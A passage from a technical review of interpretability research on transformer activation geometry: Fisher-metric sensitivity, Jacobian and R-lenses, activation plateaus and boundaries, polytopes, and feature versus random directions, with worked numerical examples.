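| 0.99 | 0.0018 | 0.000002 |

The true value for the first cell is 0.044, so the approximation is good at this distance. The first entry is 900 times as sensitive as the second at either probability. But raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 divides both sensitivities by 25, even though the logit slopes stay the same. A confident prediction therefore makes the region around an activation flat, whatever information the activation carries.

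When A has a probability of 0.99, a step of about 3.1 along the first entry lowers it to 0.01. The true KL divergence for that step is 4.5, but the formula predicts 0.42, and softmax saturation alone causes the gap. Comparing flatness across prompts therefore partly compares the model's confidence, a problem that logit slopes don't have.

In this example, the eigenvectors of $G$ mix the two entries. Moving 0.1 along the first entry and −3 along the second leaves the logit difference unchanged, so that direction has an eigenvalue of zero. Zhang proves that $G$ can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than the number of tokens minus one, which here is one. In a real model the vocabulary is much larger than the activation vector, so this bound doesn't force any eigenvalue to be zero. Zhang expects sensitivity to be very uneven even without zero eigenvalues.

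### Steepness depends on the coordinates

We can now record the first entry in units 30 times smaller, so that its numbers become 30 times larger, and the second in units 30 times larger. The slopes become 0.1 and 3, so the second entry is now the steep one. If the next layer begins by converting the units back, the model's behaviour does not change.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes this argument for any invertible linear change of coordinates. If $h = A\tilde h$, the metric in the new coordinates is $\tilde G = A^\top G A$, and a given change of activation has the same predicted KL divergence in both. In the earlier example, the step of 0.2 along the first entry becomes a step of 6 with a slope of 0.1, and still changes the logit difference by 0.6. Comparisons between steps of equal length do depend on the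 coordinates, because length does. Finding the steepest direction requires such a comparison, so the eigenvalues of $G$ determine which direction is steepest only for the coordinates in use.

In an actual transformer, the normalisation steps use the ordinary length of the vector, which is some reason to prefer the usual coordinates. But a step of length 1 in those coordinates still isn't equally typical in every direction. Zhang recommends comparing spectra in whitened coordinates, which rescale the activations to have the same variance along every axis. For the output $x + 10y$ from the first section, whitening changes the slopes from 1 and 10 to 5 and 1, which are the typical effects found there. Whitened slopes are therefore closer to the effect of a patch from another prompt.

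Picozzi also compared ten models of different architectures, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he computed the distance between every pair of contexts in a common set, once from the predicted distributions and once from the activations. The rankings of pairs by output distance were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. For activations in the middle layers, the average was 0.62. The similarity in outputs is not surprising, because models that predict the same kind of text well must make similar predictions. But the lower correlation for activations shows that models with similar behaviour can arrange their activations rather differently, so distances between activations are a doubtful guide to how a model uses them.

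Picozzi tested the formula by applying small changes to activations in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured KL divergence divided by $\frac12\delta^\top G\delta$ had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. This confirms that the calculation works in real networks, where rounding errors or extreme curvature could have made it inaccurate. The result does not extend to steps as long as a typical patch.

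### How few directions carry the sensitivity

Shafran and Geva measured $G$ over longer steps and in larger models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They took measurements at five depths, between about 20 and 95 per cent of the way through the layers. The full Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so they avoided writing it out by computing $Gv$ for one vector $v$ at a time. They carried $v$ forward to the logits, applied $F$, and backpropagated the result.

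They first moved activations along 64 random directions, at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and compared predicted with observed KL divergence. The two agreed closely, including up to 16 tokens after the changed position. The range of strengths is much wider than Picozzi's, but the check is less strict. Predicted KL grows with the square of the strength, so the predictions along a single direction span a factor of about 180,000. Across such a range, the overall match can be close even if there are sizeable errors at particular strengths. The predictions may also be more accurate for random directions than for the specific changes that researchers make when they patch in an activation from another prompt.

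Shafran and Geva then computed the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension from the first section, for the eigenvalues of $G$.

| Model | Median effective dimension |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 |

These values are 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of the residual stream's dimension. The effective dimension was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers. The sensitive directions also changed with context.

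A participation ratio doesn't count the directions that have an effect, so their conclusion that only a low-rank, context-dependent subspace affects the output is too strong. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues at the model's output end fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, at least over ranks 2 to 80. If all 4,096 eigenvalues of a matrix followed that pattern exactly, its participation ratio would be 48, about the value for Llama. But the 48 directions with the largest eigenvalues would hold only half of the total sensitivity, and the rest would be spread over about 4,000 others. A step along any one of those others would do little, but a patch moves along all of them at once, so together they could matter.

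Directions that stand for a concept have more of this sensitivity than random directions, but the advantage is small compared with what is possible. Shafran and Geva call the quantity $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$ the capacity of a direction $v$. Summed over the current and later predictions, contrastive directions had 90 per cent more capacity than random ones of the same length. Linear probes, which are directions trained to detect whether a concept is present, had 38 per cent more. If all the sensitivity were spread evenly over 47 of Llama's 4,096 directions, a direction lying entirely within those 47 would have about nine times the capacity of a random one. By that rough standard, contrastive directions lie mostly outside the sensitive region.

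### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction can be steep and still not promote the concept it represents, so Shafran and Geva split a direction's effect into three factors. They took 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust or geographic locations, and had another language model complete 304 openings like "The main takeaway is", both neutrally and in ways that expressed each concept. A concept's tokens are those that appeared only in the completions expressing it. Their total probability $P$ measures how strongly the studied model's prediction expresses the concept.

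Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token. Moving the activation by a small amount along $v$ changes $P$, per unit of movement, by

$$r^\top F J v = \text{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation run over the vocabulary, again weighted by probability. The first factor is capacity, the size of the change in the prediction regardless of its content. The second, responsiveness, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, so it is small when the concept's tokens are very improbable or already almost certain. The third factor is alignment. It lies between −1 and 1, and is high if movement along $v$ raises the concept's tokens relative to the others and negative if it lowers them.

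Suppose that in the two-token example the concept is token A and the direction is the first entry. At a probability of 0.5, the capacity is 1.5, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the alignment is 1. Multiplying their product by the step of 0.2 gives 0.15, close to the true increase of 0.146 in A's probability. At a probability of 0.99, the capacity is 0.3 and the responsiveness is 0.1, so the model's greater confidence has lowered both fivefold. They are separate terms in the formula, but both depend on the output distribution. Consistent with this, Shafran and Geva found few cases that combined high capacity with low responsiveness.

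To study responsiveness, they steered the models with contrastive and random directions and recorded which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the gain went to tokens that were among the most probable 2.5 per cent before steering. This is a weak restriction, because 2.5 per cent of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is some 3,200 tokens, which normally hold nearly all the probability already. Random directions gave the same pattern, so it comes from the softmax and the context rather than the choice of direction.

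To measure alignment, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would best promote a given concept at each activation, and compared these directions across unrelated texts. In early layers the best directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in late layers. Two directions with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects on the output, if they differ mainly in components that don't affect it. So they also moved each direction into other contexts and measured its alignment there. In early layers the moved direction achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the new context's own best direction, and in late layers at most 40%.

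A position can have high capacity but low alignment with a given direction. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva calculated the first-order effect of adding a contrastive direction for green at each position on the probability that the model answers "green". The last position had the highest capacity, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14. At the earlier token "green", the alignment was 0.88 and the predicted effect was 3.2 times as large. They report that the last position's capacity was more than three times that of earlier ones, but this can't be true of the token "green", because the other figures imply that its capacity was about half that of the last position. Either way, the position with the highest capacity was the worse of the two places to intervene.

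The largest experiment used 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. Shafran and Geva added each concept's contrastive direction at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in $P$ at the end. For every model, layer and concept, they labelled a factor high in the top quarter of cases and low in the bottom quarter. $P$ rose most when all three factors were high. Low capacity cut the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. When alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could make its tokens less probable. When all three factors were low, the effect was essentially zero.

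The product of the three factors is the first-order effect by algebra, so for small enough steps the effect must shrink when one of them does. The experiment could only have failed if the steps used for steering were too large for the first-order formula to work. It showed that the formula still works for these steps, at least in predicting the sign and rough size of the effect. The reversals are the most informative result, because a slope measured at one activation correctly predicted that a direction would have the opposite effect from the one its label describes.

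The percentages mostly reflect how much each factor varies in web text, not how important it is. If the formula held exactly and the other two factors stayed fixed, a 95 per cent drop would mean that responsiveness in the low group was a twentieth of that in the high group, and an 84 per cent drop would mean that capacity was about a sixth. The large drop for responsiveness also depends on measuring the effect in probability instead of logits, since the same rise in a logit adds very little to a tiny probability.

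We also cannot tell from a first-order decomposition whether the model relies on a direction in ordinary use. None of the three factors measures how much real activations differ along $v$, so the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network would score highly on all three.

Shafran and Geva also used the formula to choose where to steer. At each step of text generation, they calculated the predicted effect of steering at every earlier position and steered only at the quarter with the highest predictions. Another model rated the resulting text for fluency and for the presence of the concept. Compared with steering at random positions, the combined score rose in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 per cent on average. Steering at the quarter with the lowest predictions lowered it by 15.5 per cent. This is better evidence than the sorted groups that the local slope carries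 usable information, because no mathematical identity guarantees how a model will rate up to 50 tokens of text.

### Slopes averaged over many contexts

Everything so far takes the Jacobian at a single activation in a single prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) takes this to an extreme by computing a matrix that reproduces a model's output for one input almost exactly. The method holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's nonlinearity constant while computing the gradient. Similarly, if we freeze one factor of $f(x) = x\cdot x$ at $x=3$, the slope is 3, and $3\cdot 3$ gives the correct output of 9. But the true slope there is 6, so the frozen slope gives the wrong change in output when $x$ moves. Reproducing one output with a matrix is therefore not evidence that the function is nearly linear around the activation.

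Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, go the other way and average. They argue that the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use it is making of that concept at the moment. To isolate the disposition, they compute for each layer $\ell$

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

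over a thousand prompts, where $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ the same or any later position. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token, along which a push makes that token more likely on average, now or later. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Averaging the Jacobian across contexts gives different information from averaging the sensitivity. If a direction has a logit slope of +3 in half of all contexts and −3 in the other half, the average slope is zero, even though the output is steep along that direction in every context. Averaging $G$ would preserve the steepness, because $G$ contains squared slopes, but would lose the sign. Shafran and Geva found little alignment between contexts, so the J-lens, which averages Jacobians, must discard much of each prompt's local sensitivity and keep the part that has a consistent meaning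 across contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested that part mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than those in the other experiments here. In one test the model had to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the soccer direction with an equal one along the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". They then split each vector representing a whole concept into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-lens parts brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders.

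This is strong evidence that slopes predict effects better than variance does, and it involves finite changes. But the result is partly built in, because J-lens directions are defined as those that make words more likely, so they should affect which word the model says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. More surprisingly, they also observed that the same direction had a large effect at one moment and almost none at others. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read a prompt, the model later reported lightning if asked about an injected thought, but it did not say the word earlier in its answer.

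Information outside the J-lens directions can matter too. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked either for the next word or for the time in which the events took place. The word "past" appeared in the J-lens readings only when they asked about the time, yet the model's next word matched the tense in both cases. Later layers evidently used the tense even when it wasn't in a form the model was ready to name. A weak J-lens reading therefore doesn't show that an activation is unimportant.

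The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, got clearer ones by changing the backward pass in a way similar to RelP, an attribution method that replaces slopes with relevance coefficients. The model's forward computation stays identical and only the gradients differ, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a published collection of such lenses. The R-lens therefore gives better readings of early activations by departing from their true local slopes.

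Attempts to replicate the J-lens results have had mixed outcomes. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* tested a much smaller and older model, where the J-lens ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands at most layers and did worse than applying the unembedding matrix directly. That attempt used 30 text sequences and then 150, compared with the original thousand. The results barely changed with the larger number, so too little averaging may not explain the failure. The method may work less well in small models.

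## Flat regions around real activations and the sharp boundaries between them

The pullback Fisher metric describes only the immediate surroundings of an activation. To learn how far a flat region extends, researchers move the activation in many small steps, run the remaining layers at each step, and plot how much the output has changed. The slope at the start of the curve is the local sensitivity in that direction. If the path ends at another prompt's activation, the height at the end is the effect of a full patch. Comparing the slope with the height shows whether local sensitivity predicts causal importance for that replacement.

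### Moving an activation step by step

The researcher runs the model on a short prompt and saves the residual stream vector $A$ at the last token position, usually after one of the first layers. They then pick a target, either a random direction or the activation $B$ of another prompt at the same place. They run the model again several times, each time replacing $A$ with a vector further towards the target. Choosing an early layer leaves nearly the whole network to respond to the change.

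The simplest path from $A$ to $B$ is a straight line, $A + \alpha(B-A)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. If $A$ and $B$ are equally long and at right angles, the vector halfway between them is 71 per cent as long as either. Each block rescales its input, so it responds mainly to the input's direction. On this path the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, so a model that responded evenly to every change of direction would seem to respond faster in the middle.

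A straight line between two activations stays close to the sphere on which activations lie only if the two point in similar directions. If they are 60 degrees apart, the midpoint is 13 per cent shorter than the activations. Janiak and colleagues, who use straight lines, argue that these stay close to the sphere because the space has so many dimensions. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and a line between perpendicular vectors passes well inside the sphere.

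The alternative is to rotate the activation and keep its length constant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write this as

$$A(\theta) = \cos\theta\; A + \sin\theta\;\lVert A\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of the chosen direction $d$ at right angles to $A$. At 90 degrees nothing of $A$ is left. A rotation by $\theta$ moves the tip of the vector by $2\lVert A\rVert\sin(\theta/2)$, so 40 degrees is a move of 68 per cent of the vector's length.

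The response can be measured as the KL divergence of the output, or as the distance between the original and new vectors at a late layer. KL divergence has zero slope at the original activation, so its curve always starts flat, even in a model with no plateaus. If KL grew exactly with the square of the distance moved, it would reach only 23 per cent of its 90-degree value at 40 degrees. Late-layer distance normally grows in proportion to a small step, so a flat start on that measure is stronger evidence of a plateau.

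### Real and random activations in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, addressed this problem with a comparison group. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text and changed the last position's activation after the first layer. They started from both real activations and synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution, and moved both kinds in random directions.

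In the plotted constant-length runs, the KL divergence barely changes for real activations until the rotation reaches about 40 degrees. The synthetic activations have no such flat start. KL has zero slope at the starting point for both, so the way it is calculated can't explain the difference. The effect also appears in the late-layer distance and cosine similarity, so the flatness is unlikely to come only from a confident prediction saturating the softmax, as happened in the previous section's two-token example.

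Heimersheim and Mendel also calculated the output's KL divergence across the plane through three real activations. There is a plateau around each activation, and the output changes faster between them. Later experiments measured the same pattern along single lines.

They cautioned that the plateau results "really just say 'GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution'". The later layers never received synthetic activations in training, so their different response could have many explanations. The 40-degree figure also comes from changing early-layer activations in one small model, and is not a constant of language models.

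### From one prompt's activation to another's

A path between two real activations has a natural end, so it can show whether there is a second plateau on the other side. Janiak and colleagues measured

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert f(A) - f\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\rVert$$

at 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. Here $f$ runs the remaining layers in the context of the first prompt and returns the last layer's residual vector. They divided each curve by its final value $d(1)$, so that all curves rise from 0 to 1. A model that responded evenly along the path would give a straight line with slope 1.

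In one of their pairs, both prompts begin "The house at the end of the street was", and one ends with "very" and the other with "in". Qwen2-0.5B's most probable next token is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". The prompts differ only in the last token, so replacing $A$ with $B$ reproduces the second prompt's run exactly. As the activation moves from $A$ to $B$, the output residual vector hardly changes at first, then jumps, then hardly changes again. The difference between the logits for the two top predictions follows a similar curve, so the prediction jumps too.

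Another pair starts with "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" and ends in "mist" or "dust", and its curve is close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that these two activations probably share a plateau, while "very" and "in" are on different ones. But a straight line only shows that the change is evenly spread. The argument for a shared plateau works only if the total change is small, and dividing by $d(1)$ hides its size.

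They tested whether this pattern is general by sampling 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from a collection of English books and running them through Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. These runs change only the activation at the last position, so the model can still attend to the first prompt's earlier tokens. At $\alpha=1$ the output therefore depends on a mixture of the two prompts, and its distance from the original output is not the distance between the model's predictions for the two prompts.

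The median curve was steeper in the middle for larger models in both families. Larger models usually have more layers (OLMo has 16 at 1 billion parameters and 32 at 7 billion), so depth may explain part of the effect. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain any difference between those two.

The curves also sharpened steadily over training in OLMo models, starting close to straight when the weights were random. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Sharper curves could mean that the model has formed more plateaus, so that more pairs cross a boundary, or that existing boundaries have narrowed. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues coloured the plane through three OLMo-7B activations by how similar the output at each point was to the output at each of the three. Before training, the colours blend smoothly.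 Later they form solid patches with increasingly sharp edges, and in some planes a patch seems to split in two.

Their claim that plateaus follow meaning has weaker support. They sorted prompt pairs in Qwen2-0.5B by the steepest slope on the curve. Pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different ones. One flat example pairs a sentence ending "The sale of big furniture barely paid the" with one ending "Jockey to the", which share no topic. After a single layer, an activation still depends heavily on its own token, so two activations for "the" are probably a short distance apart. The sorting shows that early plateaus separate tokens, but showing that they separate meanings would require pairs with the same last token and different meanings, or with different last tokens and the same meaning.

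They also patched after the seventh layer in Qwen2-1.5B, where the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call the experiments preliminary in a workshop version of the study, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*.

### Whether Gemma is an exception

Janiak and colleagues say they saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They give no curves for Gemma and do not say which version they tested or how its results differed.

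Later measurements on Gemma-2-9B are evidence against treating the whole Gemma family as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at layer 2, using 30 five-token prompts, and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer. They describe the response to small rotations as near zero, and use such plateaus throughout their work on Gemma-2-9B and five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

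The evidence for plateaus is the shape of the response curve, which stays low before it climbs. Their summary number, the plateau-breaking angle, is not enough on its own to show that plateaus exist. It is the smallest angle at which the median response exceeds a threshold, which they set for each pair of directions at half the lower of the two directions' peak responses. A model without plateaus would also have a plateau-breaking angle, because a response that rose in a straight line would cross the threshold too.

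The two experiments also measure different things. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved activations along chosen directions rather than in a straight line from one prompt to another. Their curves show that Gemma-2-9B has flat regions around real activations, but don't show whether a path between two prompts crosses one sharp boundary. The earlier team may have tested another Gemma model, or found flat regions with more gradual edges.

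### How the layers build a plateau

Each layer could contribute a little flattening, or a few layers could do all of it. Shinkle and Heimersheim, whose 2025 work on GPT-2 Large both Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim and later researchers build on, tested this with prompts that differ only in the last token. They rotated the activation's direction from one prompt to the other and changed its length evenly, which avoids the shortening on a straight line. For an output $x$ at some step, they calculated

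$$\frac{\lVert x-x_A\rVert}{\lVert x-x_A\rVert+\lVert x-x_B\rVert}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the outputs at the two ends. This is 0 at the first output and 1 at the second.

When they recorded this quantity after each layer, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper from one layer to the next. Patching a later layer, while still reading the output at the end, made the boundary more gradual. When they kept the number of layers between patch and reading fixed and moved both through the model, plateaus formed everywhere, though early layers sharpened them more than late ones.

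A simple function shows how small contributions add up. Suppose each layer maps a position $x$ between 0 and 1 to $3x^2-2x^3$, an S-curve whose steepest slope is only 1.5.

| Starting position | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.970 | 0.997 |

Points near the ends bunch together and points near the middle move apart. The slope at the midpoint grows by a factor of 1.5 with each layer and reaches 58 after ten layers, although no single layer has a sharp boundary.

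To find out which part of a layer produces the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one type of block at a time, replacing its output at every step with its average over the whole path. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves little, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus. In these examples, then, variation in the MLPs' outputs is necessary for the plateaus and nearly enough to produce them.

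In the GPT-2 Large examples, saturated attention heads do not account for the plateau in the final output, although such heads can produce plateaus in their own outputs. A head is saturated when it gives nearly all its weight to one position, which puts it on the flat part of the softmax. This saturation caused some of attribution patching's worst misses.

LayerNorm, the step that rescales a vector before each block in GPT-2, was another possible cause of the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed LayerNorm, and got almost identical curves. A model can therefore have plateaus without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still contribute to them in models that have it. The modified model was first trained with LayerNorm, then trained further after its removal, so other components may have come to produce the plateaus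 in its place.

They then calculated the Jacobian from each MLP's input to its output along the path. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, peaks at the plateau boundary, and the peak is narrower in deeper layers. This is partly because earlier layers have already pulled most of the evenly spaced points towards one end or the other, leaving few near the boundary. The measure also combines slopes in every direction, so a Jacobian taken only along the path would match the jump in the curve more closely.

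### Barriers between real activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, extended the comparison between real and synthetic activations to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They chose an activation, took the vectors on a circle that passes through it and is centred on the origin, and ran them through a block of layers. All the vectors on this circle have the same length. At each angle they calculated the speed, meaning how far the block's output moves per unit of angle. Speed is low in flat regions and high in steep ones.

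They used harder controls than purely random vectors. They built "shuffled" activations by taking each entry from a different real activation, which preserves every entry's average and spread. They drew "Gaussian" activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and correlations between entries as the real ones.

Both kinds of control lie in regions of low speed, as real activations do, and the speed at the activation itself does not distinguish them from real ones. This seems to disagree with the GPT-2 result, but the experiments differ in several ways. For example, Finlayson and colleagues passed activations through a few middle layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel used nearly the whole network. Real and synthetic activations may differ in flatness at the activation itself only after more layers.

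Real and synthetic activations differed when the circle passed through two of them. The speed rose to a peak and fell again between two real activations, while two synthetic activations usually shared one wide region of low speed. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on 128 new pairs by measuring the height of the barrier between the two activations, counting it as zero if they shared a region. A randomly drawn real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly drawn synthetic pair in 94 to more than 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the control.

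In a single layer, the speed curves of real and synthetic activations showed no significant difference. That fits the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large, where several layers together produce the boundary. The results are useful independent support for the overall plateau picture, because the synthetic activations match real ones in most simple statistics and the models are newer and larger than GPT-2. In some experiments, the researchers removed all context except the beginning-of-sequence token to isolate the MLPs, so those results describe only how the layers process one position on its own.

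### Plateaus compared with polytopes

An older theory also divides a network's input space into regions. It begins with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and as long as no neuron switches, the network applies a fixed linear map plus a constant. Inputs with the same on/off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) labels each polytope with its pattern, a string of zeros and ones called a spline code.

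A polytope is a region where the output changes at a constant rate, which can be high or low. A plateau is a region where the output hardly changes. Two ReLU neurons can produce the function

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}\big(10(h-0.45)\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(10(h-0.55)\big)$$

The output is 0 up to $h=0.45$, rises to 1 at $h=0.55$ and stays there. It has three linear pieces, or polytopes, but only two plateaus, because the middle piece is the boundary between them. Adding neurons that cancel one another would cut the plateaus into many more pieces without changing the output.

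Linear pieces are small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that in networks with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, far below the exponential number possible in theory. They also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The count along a line stayed close to the number of neurons, and the typical distance to the nearest boundary stayed between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by that number. For a network with 192 neurons, this distance is at most 0.008. Qwen2-0.5B has more than 100,000 MLP units per token position, so under a similar rule, a path between two activations would cross a very large number of pieces. However, nobody has shown that the rule holds for trained transformers, and Qwen2's MLPs use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so the boundaries between their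 pieces are gradual.

Janiak and colleagues compared plateaus with polytopes directly in Qwen2-0.5B. Its MLPs contain gates, which control how much of a signal passes, and a gate's sign roughly corresponds to a neuron's on/off state. The researchers checked the signs of the last layer's 4,864 gates at both ends of a path. Typically hundreds or thousands had changed, although the output curve showed only one jump. They conclude that a plateau contains many polytopes.

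The count doesn't establish this, because it leaves out where on the path the gates changed sign. By the last layer, the vector entering the MLP barely moves while the activation stays on a plateau, so most of the sign changes could happen at the jump. Most of the last layer's polytopes along the path would then lie at the boundary rather than on the plateau. A better test would count sign changes step by step in the layers just after the patch, where the vector still moves evenly.

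Shinkle and Heimersheim counted how many neurons in GPT-2 Large switched on or off at each step, treating a neuron as on when its output was positive, and divided the count by how far the MLP's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the plateau boundary, fairly consistently across layers, but did not rise for a pair of prompts without plateaus. The result agrees with Black and colleagues' prediction that polytope boundaries would be denser where meaning changes. A moderate rise also implies that neurons keep switching within the plateaus. Plateaus are therefore probably larger than polytopes, but the evidence is indirect, as Janiak and colleagues say.

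### Low sensitivity before a large change

In the example of the house, the activation for "very" is in a flat region, so small steps towards the activation for "in" leave the output almost unchanged. Yet replacing the whole activation with the one for "in" changes the model's top prediction from "quiet" to "a". The activation therefore has high causal importance for that replacement despite its low local sensitivity in that direction. Finlayson and colleagues saw the same thing with languages in Llama. Circles running from English towards Chinese had two low-speed regions, and the model's most probable next token was English in one and Chinese in the other.

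Flatness predicts that replacing an activation with another from the same plateau will change the output little, which is true by definition. The slope at the starting point isn't enough to predict the effect of an arbitrary replacement, because it doesn't show whether the replacement lies across a boundary. Flatness is also a poor way to pick out unimportant activations if most real activations are in flat regions, as these experiments suggest.

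The quadratic formula for KL divergence has to fail once a step reaches a boundary. Suppose that a model chooses between two tokens and that the difference between their logits changes along a path as

$$z(\alpha) = -4 + \frac{8}{1+e^{-20(\alpha-0.5)}}$$

The model strongly prefers one token at the start and the other at the end. Using the slope at the starting point, the formula gives these predictions:

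| Start and end of the step | Predicted KL | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau to plateau, $\alpha=0$ to $1$ | 0.0000005 | 3.9 |
| Boundary to plateau, $\alpha=0.5$ to $1$ | 50 | 1.3 |

The formula misses almost the entire effect when computed at the centre of a plateau and greatly overestimates it when computed at the boundary, like the gradient estimates on the sigmoid. Adding higher-order terms does not always fix this. Every derivative of the two-neuron function above is zero at $h=0$, so a Taylor expansion of any order around that point predicts no change.

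Picozzi's close agreement between the formula and measured KL divergence is compatible with this, since he used small steps. Shafran and Geva's results are harder to reconcile with it, because they found good agreement over a wide range of strengths in models of similar size, including Gemma-2-9B. This may be because they moved activations in random directions, and did so at about a fifth of the model's depth or later, where fewer layers remain to sharpen a boundary. The wide range could also have hidden an error near a plateau's edge. Testing the formula on early-layer paths between two prompts would show whether the disagreement is real.

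The formula might rank directions correctly even where it gets the size of the effect wrong, if plateaus end soonest in the directions with the highest local sensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim allow for this by modelling the response as an unspecified function of a weighted sum over directions. The function can be flat at first and then steep, while the sum determines how far an activation can move in each direction before the plateau ends.

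Integrated gradients average slopes along the whole path, which avoids the problem only if some of the sampled points fall on the boundary. In the steepest pairs from Qwen2-0.5B, where the slope exceeded 10, most of the change could fit into a tenth of the path. Five evenly spaced points could all land on the two plateaus, and their average slope would be close to zero even though the replacement changes the prediction.

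## Whether feature directions have larger effects than random ones

The distance to the edge of a plateau depends on the direction. If a model stores concepts as directions, moving an activation along one of them should change the output after a shorter distance than moving it in a direction that represents no concept. Researchers have tested this by starting from the same activation and moving in different directions. Each test needs a baseline of supposedly meaningless directions, and several results from 2024 changed considerably when researchers chose a different baseline.

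### Why random directions are easy to beat

The simplest baseline is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere in the space. In GPT-2 small, a step in such a direction spreads about evenly over all 768 dimensions, including any that don't affect the later layers. Suppose the output depends equally on 192 dimensions and not at all on the other 576. On average, a quarter of a random step's squared length falls in those 192. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so a step that stays within the 192 has four times the average effect of a random step of the same length, whether or not its direction represents a concept.

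Directions found from real activations can have this advantage automatically, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In terms of the pullback Fisher metric $G$, the expected KL divergence for a small step of length $\alpha$ in a random direction is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(G\Sigma)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the baseline's directions and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. For isotropic directions $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the fraction is the average eigenvalue of $G$. If activations vary most where the output is most sensitive, a baseline with the same covariance as the activations has a larger expected effect.

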